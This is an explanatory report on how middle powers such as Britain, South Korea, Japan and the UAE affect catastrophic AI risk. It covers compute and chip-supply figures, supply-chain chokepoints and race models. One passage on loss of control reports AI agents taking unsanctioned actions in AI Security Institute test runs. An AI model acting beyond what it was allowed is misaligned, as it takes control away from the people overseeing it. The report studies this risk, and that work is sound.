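# Middle Powers in Frontier AI and Catastrophic Risk

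## Who the middle powers are and how they could change the risk

In the politics of artificial intelligence, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or market size to affect how advanced AI develops. American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but they depend on Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chip factories. The European Union has written binding rules for these companies' models, and a British government institute tests some of the models for dangerous abilities. South Korean, Japanese and French developers also train their own models.

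Middle powers' participation in frontier AI could change the odds of an AI catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, a permanent loss of human control over AI, or a major war. It is hard to tell whether the odds would rise or fall, partly because participation covers very different activities. A government that funds a rival model adds a competitor, while one that tests another developer's model may slow that developer down.

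### A contested label

*The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces the term "middle power" to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who placed such states between the great and the small and thought them strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the term after the Second World War. There is still no agreed definition or list of middle powers. Patrick suggests most of the G20, excluding the two superpowers, but notes that many of these countries would reject the label. India expects to become a great power. Britain and France used to be great powers and still have permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Russia also has a permanent seat, as well as a very large nuclear arsenal.

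Writers on AI tend to define middle powers by their lack of frontier AI development. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) describes them as countries with capable institutions and industry but no ability to develop frontier AI. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* uses the G20 minus the United States and China as a rough proxy, with Britain as the leading member. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition. A jurisdiction qualifies if no developer headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold taken from Californian law, and if its market, regional influence or rule-making still lets it affect how companies deploy such models. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose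 models there, though smaller ones. Kenya and Nigeria qualify because they are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers.

A definition that excludes any country with a frontier model suits a study of regulation but works less well for a study of risk. If South Korea trained a frontier model tomorrow, it would no longer count as a middle power, and researchers could not ask whether a middle power's success had made the world more dangerous. Defining the group by its ability to affect AI development avoids this problem. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, instead uses the name "AI bridge powers" for mid-sized economies that could challenge the two leaders if they pooled their resources. That name implies a fairly hopeful forecast.

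The European Union acts more like a single actor in regulation than in industrial policy. Its AI Act is a single law with duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and Schwab and colleagues map EU law separately from that of France and Germany. On industrial policy, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes member states competing over where data centres go, whose national champion leads and who pays. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, before the EU signed in June 2026.

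The United Arab Emirates and India are harder to place. Both are in Schwab and colleagues' sample, but neither is among the ten countries named as examples in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the Astralis Foundation's call for grant proposals, which sets no fixed list. The funders want middle powers involved so that a wider range of democracies has a say, and the Emirates is a monarchy. Yet the Emirates has money for chips and energy to run them, and Leicht credits it with getting Washington to change its chip-export rules through negotiation. India has a vast market. Both can affect how AI develops, so both belong among the middle powers, but they might not act alongside Britain and Japan. Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for aligning with one another. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging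 Middle Powers Alignment?* starts from his remark.

### What frontier AI requires

Developers need an enormous amount of processing power, usually called compute, to train a model on text, images and other data, and then more to run it for customers. The chips that supply it are difficult to make. Taiwan produces a large share of the most advanced ones, using machines and materials from Europe and Japan. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds it data quickly, and South Korea leads in making it. Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that only a few firms or countries can perform them. The finished chips go by the thousand into data centres, which need cooling, fast networks and a large, steady supply of electricity.

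The remaining ingredients are researchers and money. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) notes that the United States and China have a large share of the world's compute, investment and best researchers. Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, while the EU's current tender for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion in public funds.

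Hardly any country can supply everything it needs for AI by itself. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, has backing from 44 companies and organisations. Yet its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls, the rules that restrict sales of chips, equipment or models abroad. A government that pays for "sovereign AI", meaning systems it can use without another state's permission, may still need that permission to get the hardware.

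### Four roles

Middle powers take part in four ways, and one country often plays several at once.

| Role | What the state or its companies do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Train general-purpose models | South Korea's publicly supported consortia, Japan's Noetra, France's Mistral AI |
| Hosting | Provide land, power and permits for data centres, whoever owns the chips | The United Arab Emirates, the EU's planned "gigafactories" |
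| Supplying | Make chips, memory, or the machines and materials behind them | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan |
| Testing and regulating | Examine models for dangerous abilities and set legal duties | Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Act |

A host can refuse a permit or cut the power, even if it doesn't know how to build a model and has no say over what the foreign owner of the chips trains on them. A supplier can influence how many chips exist and who receives them. Testers need neither chips nor a national champion, but they do need developers to give them access, and their findings matter only if somebody acts on them. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every testing body in the sample without the power to act on its results.

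### The catastrophes at issue

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts the dangers into four categories. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt to frontier development, and they rate the danger higher than many researchers do. Their categories are useful even to people who think the danger is much lower.

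Misuse means people use AI to do great harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and humans can no longer stop them. Small versions of this have already happened. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action during ten test runs at Britain's AI Security Institute. War could start because a state fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, or because automated weapons speed up a crisis.

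Barnett and Scher's remaining category is authoritarian lock-in, in which a company, a government or a small group might use AI to dominate everyone else. Others call this extreme concentration of power. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* explains why it might last. Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, citizens rebelled or foreign powers stepped in, and a global regime with advanced AI could become resistant to all three. Foreign intervention is directly relevant to middle powers, since it is possible only if some foreign power still has the means to intervene.

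Several of these outcomes become more likely when developers or states race, that is, when they develop AI faster and with less care because a rival might get there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. It adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

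How hard a race is to stop depends on what the racers want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if the other did too, and races only because it fears the other won't. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, because a state that cares about survival should also fear a war or a system it cannot control. If they are right, evidence that the other side is holding back would matter a great deal, and someone would have to provide it.

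### How participation could raise the risk

A new frontier developer is another party that might cut corners on safety and that would have to agree to a coordinated pause. Barnett and Scher argue that each additional actor able to do frontier work makes such a pause more difficult. A newcomer can also affect the risk without being in the lead. A company far ahead of its rivals can hold a model back to fix a fault and stay ahead, but a close follower could overtake it during the delay. Formal race models give different estimates of how strong such effects are.

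Technology can also leak. A terrorist group or hostile state that obtained stolen model weights, the numbers produced by training, could run the model on suitable hardware and gain capabilities it could not build itself. Each foreign data centre that holds a frontier model's weights is another site to guard. A middle-power developer might also publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and nobody can later recall. Developers that cannot compete on quality have commercial reasons to do this.

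Governments may offer lax rules to attract investment. A state that is behind in AI is especially tempted to do this, because light regulation costs less than building a data centre.

Middle powers could also raise the risk of conflict. Taiwan's disputed status is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more dangerous. They doubt that either superpower would lightly attack the other's AI programme, because both have nuclear weapons. A frontier project in a country without nuclear weapons would depend on allies for that protection. Middle powers might also start a conflict themselves. Leicht imagines that states left behind by AI might sanction laboratories or sabotage data centres. An essay from Forethought, a research group, favours stronger middle powers but concedes that a world of many strong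 states is more prone to war and reckless competition, and less able to contain weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered diseases. The essay adds that alerting these governments to superintelligence could bring it sooner.

### How participation could lower it

The same essay also presents the opposing case, that if one country dominates the world and its political system fails, everyone shares the failure. Having several capable states limits the concentration of power and leaves room to try different ways of governing after advanced AI arrives. Ben Harack, who contributed to an Oxford proposal for a multinational AI project, argued to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations that a world split between two AI powers drifts towards militarisation, and that a collaborative third option would improve the chance of avoiding war.

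Middle powers might also use their bargaining power for safety. A country that makes equipment nobody else can make could ask for slower development, or for a say in how the most powerful systems behave, in exchange for continued supply. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an analysis of a race without international coordination, is pessimistic about this for any state acting alone. Using this bargaining power is also dangerous. Forethought's version involves a credible threat to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States, and eventually an allied ability to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its side of the deal. That could lead to caution or to war, depending on how Washington responded.

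Other contributions carry less of this danger. Independent testing can find a dangerous ability that a developer missed or had commercial reasons to play down. Neutral verification, in which a third country checks that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, would address the trust dilemma directly. Neither the United States nor China would be satisfied by the other's inspectors, but both might be satisfied by a third country's. Safety research can be used in other countries even when the institutions that produced it cannot operate there. Singapore has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on research priorities.

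### Compared with what?

Middle powers that do not build frontier AI will still use it. The alternative to building it is therefore to buy it from American or Chinese companies, or to download Chinese open-weight models, which Brookings describes as near the frontier and very cheap.

The Oxford blueprint describes the choice for buyers in that world as dependency or weakness. If they adopt foreign systems, the supplier can restrict service, take data or withhold its best models. In June 2026, Washington briefly cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. If buyers hold off, they fall further behind. Gideon Rachman, in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls backing one superpower and hoping for the best the "Vassal's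 Wager". This strategy works only if the superpower reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war. Even then, the country that backed it has no recourse if the superpower turns on it.

Others think that buying AI from abroad is a tolerable position for middle powers. The Foundation for American Innovation's paper urges them to compete at using imported AI well in government and industry, since they have lost the contest to build it. A Forethought piece suggests that if several AI companies keep undercutting one another, much of the profit might go to whoever has the factories, skilled labour and customer relationships, most of which are outside the United States. Winter-Levy argues that the buyer's position depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. When progress is fast and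 the gap is wide, the US government has both the means and the motive to ration access. If the gap is small, a buyer cut off by one seller can go elsewhere.

Each role a middle power could play also has to be compared with a different alternative. The alternative to building a model is importing one, which the country could still test and regulate. Dutch and South Korean firms would go on supplying the chip industry whether or not their governments paid for a national model, and the alternative to putting conditions on those sales is selling without them. The alternative to testing by a middle power is whatever checks the developers and their own governments would carry out anyway.

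## What the figures show about compute, models and chip supply

No middle power can match the two leaders in money, chips or engineers. The size of each country's gap depends on the measure, and some widely quoted figures omit much of what matters for a particular country.

### Investment

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual data survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts private investment in American AI companies at $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China. Britain came next with $5.9 billion, followed by France with $4.4 billion and Canada with $4.3 billion. South Korea attracted $1.8 billion and Japan $1.1 billion, slightly less than Belgium. The thirteen countries ranked below China attracted about $37.5 billion in total, less than the $40 billion OpenAI raised in a single round in March 2025.

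The figures come from Quid, a data company, which adds up deals such as venture capital and private equity for AI companies with more than $1.5 million in funding since 2013. They exclude government money and what established companies spend from their own revenue. These omissions matter a great deal for China, where state-initiated "guidance funds" put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. They also matter for South Korea, where LG, SK Telecom and Naver all train models without needing venture capital.

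The Emirates is not among the top fifteen countries for 2025. Yet its state-backed investor MGX joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, a venture that plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on data centres in the United States. A tally by the home country of the company receiving the money leaves out that kind of participation.

The OECD, using data from the British firm Preqin, puts venture-capital investment in 2025 at $194 billion for the United States, $15.8 billion for the EU, $13.9 billion for China and $13.8 billion for Britain. Its figure for Britain is more than twice Quid's. The United States is far ahead in both datasets, but I would be wary of any ranking of the countries behind it.

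### Installed compute

Analysts usually express installed compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 processors that would do the same work. Stanford HAI estimates that the world had about 17.1 million at the end of 2025, and that the total had grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. The estimate is based on chip designers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports, which indicate how many chips exist but not where they went.

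The most recent estimate of where AI compute is located is in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. That leaves around 18% for all other countries combined.

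An older method lists known clusters of AI chips. Using this method, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world total in May 2025 and China had 15%, with Germany, Japan and France playing marginal roles. The two methods agree fairly well, but the list was incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset, which became part of Epoch's, covered only 10–20% of global performance. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because so little information about Chinese computing is public.

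Customs records also have gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch AI made one estimate from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence about resale within China, and the two ranges overlap substantially. Malaysia seems to be one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A transit country can therefore affect the race even if it has no frontier model.

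A chip's location doesn't determine who controls it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and they run data centres in many countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where the work happens. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, while operations in Switzerland account for one. Vietnam hosts operations in four positions, but Vietnamese firms are linked to one. Neither hosting the work nor being home to the firm gives a government control by itself.

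Counts of data centres are even less informative. Stanford HAI lists 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, but warns that the count ignores size, computing capacity and use.

Planned sites could raise the middle powers' share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced gigawatt-scale sites totalling 5 GW in the Emirates, 5 GW in India, 4 GW in South Korea, 3.6 GW in Canada and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. All the world's AI data centres together had about 29.6 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. Many of the planned sites may never open, and the forecast says the largest projects could be riskier than American or European ones. It projects that the world outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of compute by the end of the decade.

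### Counting models

Stanford HAI's count of "notable" models uses a list that Epoch AI curates by hand. Epoch looks for models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. A model belongs to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so an international project can count for more than one country.

The first count for 2025 used the February 2026 version of the list. South Korea's science ministry then asked Stanford to check the Korean entries. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reported that South Korea's total would rise from five to eight, and that five of the eight models came from the government's programme to support national models. The ministry later also gave higher totals for the two leading countries, and Brookings cites those totals.

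| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 | Notable models, first count | Notable models, ministry's later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 50 | 59 |
| China | $12.4 billion | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | 5 | 8 |
| Britain | $5.9 billion | 1 | not given |
| France | $4.4 billion | 1 | not given |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | 1 | not given |

South Korea came third on either count, but its total rose by more than half after a ministry's request, which suggests the measure is imprecise. The request may well have been justified, since people compiling such a list by hand can easily miss models. The list may also be missing models from other countries whose ministries haven't asked for corrections.

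Another count, by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts China ahead of the United States. Of 164 frontier models in 2025, Chinese organisations released 79, American ones 68 and the rest of the world 17. Akimitsu also took the data from Epoch but does not define "frontier", so the reason for the disagreement can only be inferred. The most likely reason is that Akimitsu did not apply the notability test. Epoch keeps a larger dataset without that test, and has said that Chinese models were historically less likely to pass it. Akimitsu's count has 44 more Chinese models than the ministry's but only nine more American ones, which is roughly what dropping the test would produce.

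Neither total measures capability, because one developer can add several entries to a list by releasing variants of one design, while another puts the same effort into a single much stronger system. Weighting models by the compute used to train them gives a closer measure. The writer Dror Poleg weighted Epoch's notable-model list up to August 2026 this way and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute, which leaves very little for the middle powers.

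Use is similarly lopsided. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of activity in July 2026 and American developers 33%, according to Akimitsu, leaving about 1% for everyone else. These figures cover only one platform and exclude, for example, companies that run Mistral's models on their own servers.

Britain's place depends heavily on whether one counts foreign-owned developers as British. Epoch AI has credited Britain with 42 large-scale models over the years and the EU with 45. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned, probably accounts for many of the British models. The British government can talk to DeepMind's managers and regulate its offices, but Google decides what DeepMind trains.

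### How far behind the frontier

Analysts measure a country's lag as the number of months it takes to match a given level after an American model reaches it. The most systematic estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

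The gap has probably narrowed since. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) credited with nearly erasing the American lead. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), but a model can do well at that and still lag at other tasks.

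There appears to be no comparable estimate for South Korean, French, Emirati or Japanese models. The Chinese figure is a rough minimum, since each of these countries must be at least as far behind as China unless it has a model better than China's best. How much further behind they are is unclear, but their small share of training compute suggests a wide gap. Brookings is impressed by South Korea's results given its resources, but accepts that Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese systems.

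Benchmark scores for all four countries would help, but they could also mislead. A developer that trains a Chinese open-weight model further might end up with a model that scores only a few months behind the frontier, even though it could not have produced that model alone. For the question of racing, this dependence matters more than the score, because the developer would need far more compute to overtake the company whose model it started from.

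The significance of a lag measured in months also depends on how fast models are improving. A model seven months old is slightly worse than the newest one when progress is slow, but when progress is fast it may be unable to do work that the newest one does easily.

### The chip supply chain

Middle powers are much stronger in hardware. Akimitsu measures how concentrated each step is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to review mergers. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

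Akimitsu also calculates the index for the home countries of frontier models, and finds that it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 as production consolidated in the United States and China. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models. The index for individual developers is around 490, so many companies are competing, but almost all of them are in those two countries.

Akimitsu's figures for the chip supply chain are mostly market estimates for 2025:

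| Step | Who leads | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Other fabrication equipment and lithography together | Five firms | 70% | not available |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | not available |
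| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| Chip-design software | Three firms | 74% | 2,030 |
| AI processors | Nvidia (United States) | 86% | not available |

**Lithography.** A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. ASML is the only company that makes machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which manufacturers need for the most advanced chips. No other firm in the table has a complete monopoly.

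Japan's position in chip materials and equipment is harder to express as a single share because it is spread over many products. Tokyo Electron is among the largest equipment makers, and Shin-Etsu and Sumco are among the largest producers of silicon wafers. The five-firm totals in the table include companies from other countries, so they don't measure Japan's share. Japan matters partly because a chip factory needs many specialised inputs and can stall if one is missing.

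**Memory.** SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory in Akimitsu's data. The largest supplier has 57% of the market and the concentration index is 4,174, which implies that the other two have about 21% or 22% each. South Korea's two firms would then have nearly four-fifths of the market.

**Fabrication and packaging.** TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory stacks into one unit, which Epoch AI tracks as a separate constraint on chip supply. The 92% figure for Taiwan's share of fabrication comes from 2021 research, and TSMC's American expansion began operating in 2025, so the current share may be somewhat lower.

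American companies lead in processor design and design software. Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at a little over 60%, well below the 86% in the table. The two figures probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and these chips count towards installed compute but not necessarily towards sales of AI processors.

China has chokepoints further up the supply chain, in minerals. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes about 90% of rare earths. Akimitsu attributes this to decisions about where to build refineries, since the ores are more widely spread. Other countries could build refineries too, given time and money, but for now middle powers that supply the United States are exposed to China, whatever their relations with Washington.

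### Why a chokepoint is hard to use

A supplier can exploit a chokepoint by raising its price or by refusing to sell. Higher prices do little if the input is a small part of the final cost. In Akimitsu's notation, where *C* is the cost of a product, *p* the price of one input and *θ* that input's share of the cost:

∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = *θ*

If an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds about 0.1% to the cost of the chip. Refusing to sell the input is far more powerful, because nobody can make the chip without it. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

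The Netherlands would find it harder to do the same. ASML assembles its machines there but relies on American technology, including a light source developed in San Diego. American "foreign direct product" rules, which Brookings mentions, extend export controls to some semiconductor equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington can block a sale between two other countries. The rules do not force ASML to sell to American customers, and the Dutch government could in principle stop those sales. A threat to sell the machines to China instead would be much less credible.

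Washington could also retaliate through licence conditions on advanced processors, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and a trade law covering semiconductor imports, according to Brookings. Security pressure would be especially serious for Japan and South Korea, which rely on the United States for defence as well as for Nvidia's chips. Brookings concludes that middle powers should not treat their supply positions as leverage at all. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

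A supplier that refuses to sell also loses revenue immediately. A South Korean memory maker that stopped serving Nvidia would struggle to find another customer of that size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei would buy more memory if it could, but its processors are also weaker than Nvidia's. Because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, a supplier cannot easily lose a few buyers and rely on sales to the rest.

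How long the pressure lasts depends on how quickly the buyer finds a substitute. Export controls, for example, restrict Huawei's access to foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute could drop to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it gets no foreign memory. If South Korea cut off American buyers, they would start from a better position than Huawei because Micron already makes high-bandwidth memory. They have no other source for ASML's machines, but the machines already in chip factories would keep running as long as someone could maintain them. A Dutch embargo would therefore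 slow the growth in chip supply well before it reduced the existing supply.

Winter-Levy suggests that a country might use its chokepoint in the supply chain to make Washington reluctant to cut off the country's access to frontier models. This is much easier than forcing a change in American policy, because deliveries can continue as normal and the government only has to make a later interruption seem possible. This use of a chokepoint is most valuable when progress is fast and the frontier premium is large.

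### Possible racers and likely suppliers

South Korea is the strongest candidate to become a racer. It has several developers of general-purpose models and large companies to fund them, and it makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. It still depends on American processors, and the figures show no sign that it is about to catch up with China.

France has Mistral AI and comparatively strong private investment, but Stanford's first count for 2025 includes only one notable French model. The UAE could become an important host for computing if its 5 GW of announced capacity is built. Whether that would put it in the race to build frontier AI depends on who gets to use the chips, since an American company training its next model in Abu Dhabi would add to American capability. Britain attracts more private investment than any other middle power, though Google owns its best-known AI laboratory.

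Japan is mainly a supplier for now. The Noetra project's planned 27,500 processors would amount to less than 2% of the compute installed worldwide at the end of 2025, even if each were as powerful as ten H100s. Taiwan and the Netherlands are even more clearly suppliers.

A country's total compute is a poor guide to how many chips it can put on a single training run, which is one of the things a developer needs to compete at the frontier. A country with 2% of the world's compute, all held by one determined developer, could train a larger model than a country with 5% divided among hundreds of cloud customers. The figures also don't show whether a South Korean or French competitor would make American companies move faster. That depends on how close the competitor seems and what those companies think they would lose by waiting.

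## What mathematical models say about adding competitors to a race

Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models of races to study whether a new competitor makes the others hurry. In most of these models, extra competitors make a disaster more likely. But the competitors are usually equals, and a newcomer that is far behind the leaders or unusually careful adds less risk or even reduces it.

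### Teams that cannot compare themselves

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

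A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. When *μ* is large, dropping them rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. The extra danger costs it *ε*/*n*, because its lower safety does harm only in the cases where it would have won anyway. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability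 of disaster is therefore:

1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* < *en*, and 0 otherwise

Adding teams gives each team less reason to be careful, but only because each is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong. Taking less care improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has.

With *μ* = 1, the formula gives the risks in the first two columns below. The last column shows what happens when every team knows every other team's capability.

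| Teams | No information, *e* = 1 | No information, *e* = 0.5 | Public information, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% |

When teams have no information, the risk depends on their enmity multiplied by the number of teams. A third team as hostile as the first two raises the risk from 50% to 67%. If its arrival halved everyone's enmity, the risk would fall to 33%. If it cut enmity by one third, the risk would stay at 50%.

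This gives some encouragement to a middle power that hopes to build frontier AI and calm the superpowers at the same time, but only if its entry makes them less hostile to each other, because the model has a single value of *e* for everybody. Japan's being on good terms with both Washington and Beijing would not be enough, and it is hard to see why training another AI system would reduce the hostility between them.

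### Knowing who is close behind

Real developers know roughly how their capabilities compare, from benchmarks and from using each other's products. When capabilities are public in the model, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, *Δ*, over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its payoff from winning. Letting the leader win would give it *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can choose that level of safety, up to a maximum of 1, before the second team finds it worthwhile to undercut.

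If the leading team has capability 0.9, the second team has 0.3, and there is full enmity between teams, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. Adding a third team with capability 0.2 doesn't change this. If the third team has capability 0.8 instead, the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

By this rule, a South Korean developer would have no effect on an American leader's precautions as long as a Chinese developer was closer behind. If the South Korean developer became the nearest rival, its effect could be severe. The rule probably understates the influence of developers further behind, since real companies can't be sure who will make the next breakthrough. It is still a reason to care more about how far a newcomer is from the frontier than about how many countries have a national model.

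Enmity could also differ between pairs of teams, a refinement that Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not work out. The comparison above uses the second team's enmity toward the leader, so if the only close follower has an enmity of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. An allied follower that would be content with an American success therefore puts less pressure on the United States to cut precautions than a hostile one at the same distance.

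In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and adding teams can reduce the risk. Strong teams are careful and only weak ones skimp on precautions, so a disaster requires a weak winner, which is less likely when there are more teams. But every team also becomes somewhat more willing to skimp as the number of teams grows. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, teams take full precautions above a capability of 1.5 if there are two of them, 2 if there are three, and 3 if there are five. The risk is 4.7% for two teams, 3.1% for three and 4.0% for five.

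The exception arises only when capability matters much more than corner-cutting, and the gain is less than two percentage points. When capability matters less (low *μ*), extra teams make things worse here too. Armstrong and colleagues generally favour merging teams and think splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

### The price of waiting

These teams each make one choice, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race over time, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs divide their compute between serving customers, safety research and capabilities research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of the systems it already has.

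Gan asks how large a reduction in danger would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. This "hurdle" is measured in cumulative hazard, a running total of monthly dangers that is close to a probability when it is small. For *N* competing labs it is:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, the percentage by which a lab marks down a payoff that arrives a month later. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share *π* of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. With *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, each of three competing labs has a hurdle of about 8.3% a month. If the labs followed one rule chosen for their joint benefit, the hurdle would be *r*, or 0.25%.

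Both parts of the formula grow with the number of labs. With more labs, each is responsible for a smaller fraction of the total danger but still keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. Each also has more rivals to take the prize from. The prize's share of industry value shrinks as labs join, but too slowly to cancel this out.

| | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe risk |
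|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, the risk is the same with five labs as with four because in both cases the labs put every chip not reserved for safety into capability research, which is the maximum the model allows.

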